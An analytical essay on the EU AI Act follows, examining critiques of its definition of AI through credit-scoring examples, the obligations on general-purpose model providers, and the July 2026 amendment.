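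According to Herman, Ződi finds the definition of AI too general and too abstract. He thinks it doesn't clearly distinguish ordinary algorithms from truly "intelligent" systems, so people can't be sure which software the Act covers. Herman also reports the objection that the definition is static while AI systems keep learning, so the Act's risk categories may gradually stop matching how the technology works.

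The definition of AI that Herman's summary puts in quotation marks is not the Act's wording, and it leaves out inference, the element that is supposed to exclude ordinary software.

### A hand-written rule and a learned model

Article 3(1) defines an AI system by seven elements. The system is machine-based, operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment and has explicit or implicit objectives. It infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings.

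Suppose a bank's staff write a program that refuses a loan if repayments would exceed 40 per cent of the applicant's income. The program would refuse someone who earns €2,000 a month and would have to repay €850, or 42.5 per cent. A second bank gives a machine-learning program the records of 50,000 old loans, and the program finds which combinations of income, debt and payment history tended to end in default.

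| Element of Article 3(1) | Hand-written rule | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Yes | Yes |
| Some autonomy | Yes | Yes |
| May adapt after deployment (optional) | No | Only if it keeps learning |
| Objectives | Yes | Yes |
| Infers how to generate outputs | No | Yes |
| Outputs such as decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Influences its surroundings | Yes | Yes |

The two programs differ only in that the second uses inference. Recital 12 says the definition of AI should not cover systems that simply carry out rules written by people, so the first bank's program is outside the Act. The second bank's program is covered, and it is high-risk because the European Commission counts credit scoring that can deny people a loan as high-risk.

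A third bank is harder to classify. It uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to turn its old loans into a table of points. The table adds points for a high income and deducts them for a missed payment. An experienced loan officer could have written the same table by hand, without the data, and the bank would refuse exactly the same people.

The Commission's guidelines on the definition, published in February 2025, don't settle this case. They exclude some systems that can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and they mention linear and logistic regression in a passage on established optimisation methods. Lenders have used logistic regression for decades, so the third bank could argue that its scoring involves no AI. A supervisor could reply that the passage concerns ways of speeding up calculations, not deciding who gets a loan. The guidelines are not binding,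 and only the EU Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

Some systems built on hand-written rules count as AI. Recital 12 includes programs that reason from knowledge encoded by experts, such as early systems for medical diagnosis. A single lending rule is not AI, but a program that draws conclusions by combining 2,000 rules might be. The complaint that Herman reports is therefore fair for cases between these two. The guidelines weaken Ebers's objection that the definition covers almost all software, but they do so by creating doubt about whether common statistical methods count as AI.

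Ződi seems to have become less worried. According to *The evolving role of legal scholarship* (Berkes, 2025), he said at the September 2025 event that he had at first found the Commission's "soft, philosophical" definitions impractical for IT professionals. But he concluded that most organisations would be able to tell which of their systems the Act covers. That is plausible, since few companies would struggle to tell whether a payroll program or a chatbot is AI.

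The objection about continuous learning is weaker, because the Act deals with learning systems through its rules on conformity assessment and doesn't need to do so in its definition of AI. A provider that plans to retrain its credit model every month can describe the retraining in its original documentation, and changes within that plan do not require a new assessment. A new assessment is required if an unplanned change affects compliance.

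### The functional test

Herman reports that Ződi would separate adaptive systems from traditional rule-based ones. Ződi would identify AI by its role in supporting decisions, its ability to learn and its effect on society, as well as by its technical features.

This doesn't clearly separate the first two banks. Both programs determine who gets a loan, and a refusal from either has the same effect on the applicant. They differ only in whether they learn. If a system has to meet all three criteria, the hand-written rule stays outside the Act, as it does now. If two are enough, the rule becomes AI, which defeats the purpose of separating it from adaptive systems. Herman does not say how Ződi would weigh the criteria. The third bank's table is still hard to classify too, because it came from data but has not learned anything since.

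Social effect is also awkward to use in a definition. A provider may not know it before the sale, since the same model might be used for 200 applications at a small lender and two million at a large one. The Act already sorts AI systems into tiers by possible harm, so using harm in the definition too would mainly exclude harmless systems, which are subject to almost no duties anyway.

Ződi's slides from January 2025 support part of Herman's account. In *A jogi technológiákból fakadó kihívások, valamint azok veszélyei és hatása az életminőségre* ("Challenges arising from legal technologies, and their dangers and effect on the quality of life"), a talk on legal technology, Ződi (2025) distinguishes machine learning from automation. He calls explainability the greatest challenge, because a neural network relies on statistical patterns that often nobody has stated explicitly. With one technique,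 a rejected borrower can learn what would have changed the result, for example that an income $5,000 higher would have secured the loan. This helps the borrower, but it doesn't explain why the bank should treat that income as the limit.

Explainability is a good reason to regulate learned models more strictly than hand-written rules. But a borrower may want a person to review a decision made by either, and the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive provides for this whenever a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness. A sectoral law like this doesn't need to define AI. That is a better argument for Ződi's 2019 position than the functional test, although Herman does not attribute it to him.

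### Models without a fixed use

A credit model has one main use, which determines its risk tier, whereas a large language model can suggest recipes, write code or rank job applicants. In his slides on generative AI, Ződi describes the difficulty ChatGPT created when it appeared in November 2022, a year and a half after the Commission proposed the Act. It could be used for "anything", and it was already finished, so regulators could not control its development. Its inner workings were a trade secret, and Ződi suspects that its developers trained it on copyrighted and personal data obtained unlawfully.

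Legislators responded with separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Kóródi's *Az AI fejlesztők felelőssége (AI Act, GDPR)* ("The liability of AI developers") quotes the definition, which covers models that show significant generality, can perform a wide range of tasks and can be built into many other systems. Chambers' *The EU AI Act and General-Purpose AI* gives OpenAI's GPT series and the image generator Midjourney as examples. The rules also apply to providers outside the EU that place a model on the EU market (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

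Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required the provider of a new model to:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities could cause large-scale harm.

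The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of this total is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it is trained on). A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the threshold. With 24 trillion tokens, the same model just exceeds it.

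The provider must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The provider can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, and the Commission can designate smaller models. This flexibility is necessary because the threshold measures computation, and a better training method could produce a more dangerous model with less computation.

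The European Commission's *Iránymutatások az általános célú MI-modellek szolgáltatóira vonatkozó, a mesterséges intelligenciáról szóló jogszabály* (2025) gives guidance on which providers have these duties. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice, finalised in July 2025 according to the Országgyűlési Könyvtár's *EU MI-rendelet végrehajtása* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. It can demand documents, test a model and order the provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

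These rules address some of Ződi's points. The copyright policy and the training summary respond to his suspicion about data, and the AI Office can see documentation that is not public. His point that the model is already finished was true of ChatGPT in 2022, but developers of new models can plan for the rules from the start.

A more lasting problem is that general-purpose models have no fixed use. Suppose an employer pastes CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks it to rank them. The chatbot's developer did not offer it for recruitment, so it was not high-risk. By giving it this purpose, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, and would then have to document a system it did not build.

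The 2026 amendment spells out the help that the original developer must give in such cases, including technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. Failing to provide it can lead to a fine. But the developer owes no such help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one, and the employer still keeps the duties.

Regulating the model as well as its uses is still sensible, because only the developer knows how it trained the model. The general-purpose rules fit poorly into the pyramid because they depend on what a model can do, and one model may be used in products on several tiers.

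Ződi expects these rules to help mainly in finding out what went wrong. According to Berkes, Ződi has also warned that their emphasis on transparency could create a "sea of data" that the public cannot analyse. He wants experts, researchers and civil society groups to interpret the data.

### No-go zones for language models

In his January 2025 talk, Ződi responds differently to general-purpose models. He argues that language models cannot handle complicated legal situations and decisions, mainly because they have no access to reality and only produce texts from other texts. This is less true of current models, many of which can search databases and interpret photographs. He also expects models to become more accurate, and asks whether people want them to decide important questions in their lives. He suggests that no-go zones may be necessary.

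Ződi was discussing legal work in this talk, not the Act's rules for model providers. Still, a no-go zone would avoid the problem that general-purpose models have no fixed use, because it would restrict what a court or an authority may do with a model, whoever developed it. The Act is more permissive, classifying AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law as high-risk rather than banning it.

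### The July 2026 amendment

The European Union adopted its amendment to the Act on 8 July 2026. The amendment comes closest to Ződi's 2019 position in its treatment of machinery, for which legislators chose "a sectoral approach". Machinery now has the same status as cars and aircraft, so most of the Act no longer applies to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to machinery law, and these must apply by August 2028.

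This only partly fits Ződi's view, because the new requirements must reflect the general ones and give a consistent level of protection. Factory robots will come under their own law, with much the same content. Hiring and credit scoring remain under the general requirements. Berkes reports that in September 2025 Ződi still doubted that one framework could suit such different sectors.

At the same event, Ződi complained that in EU digital lawmaking "we don't think through the relationship between the rules". The amendment deals with some of the overlaps. A high-risk system that meets the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Deployers can copy relevant parts of their data protection impact assessment into the fundamental rights assessment, which saves work but does little to remedy the "ticking exercise" that Ződi predicted.

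Supervision has become more centralised but not much simpler. If the developer of a general-purpose model also sells a hiring system based on it, the AI Office now supervises that system, but a national authority normally does so if an independent firm builds the same system on the same model.

According to Berkes, Ződi also expected compliance to focus on soft law, meaning guidance and other non-binding rules, because relying on binding law alone would be unworkable. The reason for postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 supports this view. In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators say that the late standards had made compliance harder than expected.

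The two new prohibitions, on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, apply from 2 December 2026. They partly address the problem of general-purpose systems, because they can cover an image generator regardless of its intended purpose. The generator's provider needs adequate safeguards. Measures suggested in the recitals include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output.

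Engineers can test such safeguards by counting how often a system produces a forbidden image in 1,000 attempts. But they cannot tell from an image alone whether the person in it consented, and the regulation does not define "adequate" numerically. Ződi's objection to measuring fundamental rights therefore also applies to part of this rule.

The amendment leaves the definition of AI unchanged. A new annex, which classifies systems for the bodies that assess them, includes a code for symbolic AI and expert systems. This confirms that the Act's definition of AI covers more than machine learning, but it doesn't help the third bank with its table of points.

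The amendment also keeps the conformity assessment as the main check on high-risk systems, but reduces some of the information available to the public. Providers that claim an exemption from high-risk status must still register, though their entries will be shorter. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says this will make it hard to track systems across countries. Civil society groups will also have less data to interpret for the public, a role Ződi wanted them to take.

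The exemption for hiring systems already on the market may last for years, because if one copy is lawfully sold before 2 December 2027, later copies of the same design sold to private employers are also exempt. Applicants ranked by an exempt system will have to rely mainly on data protection and equality law.
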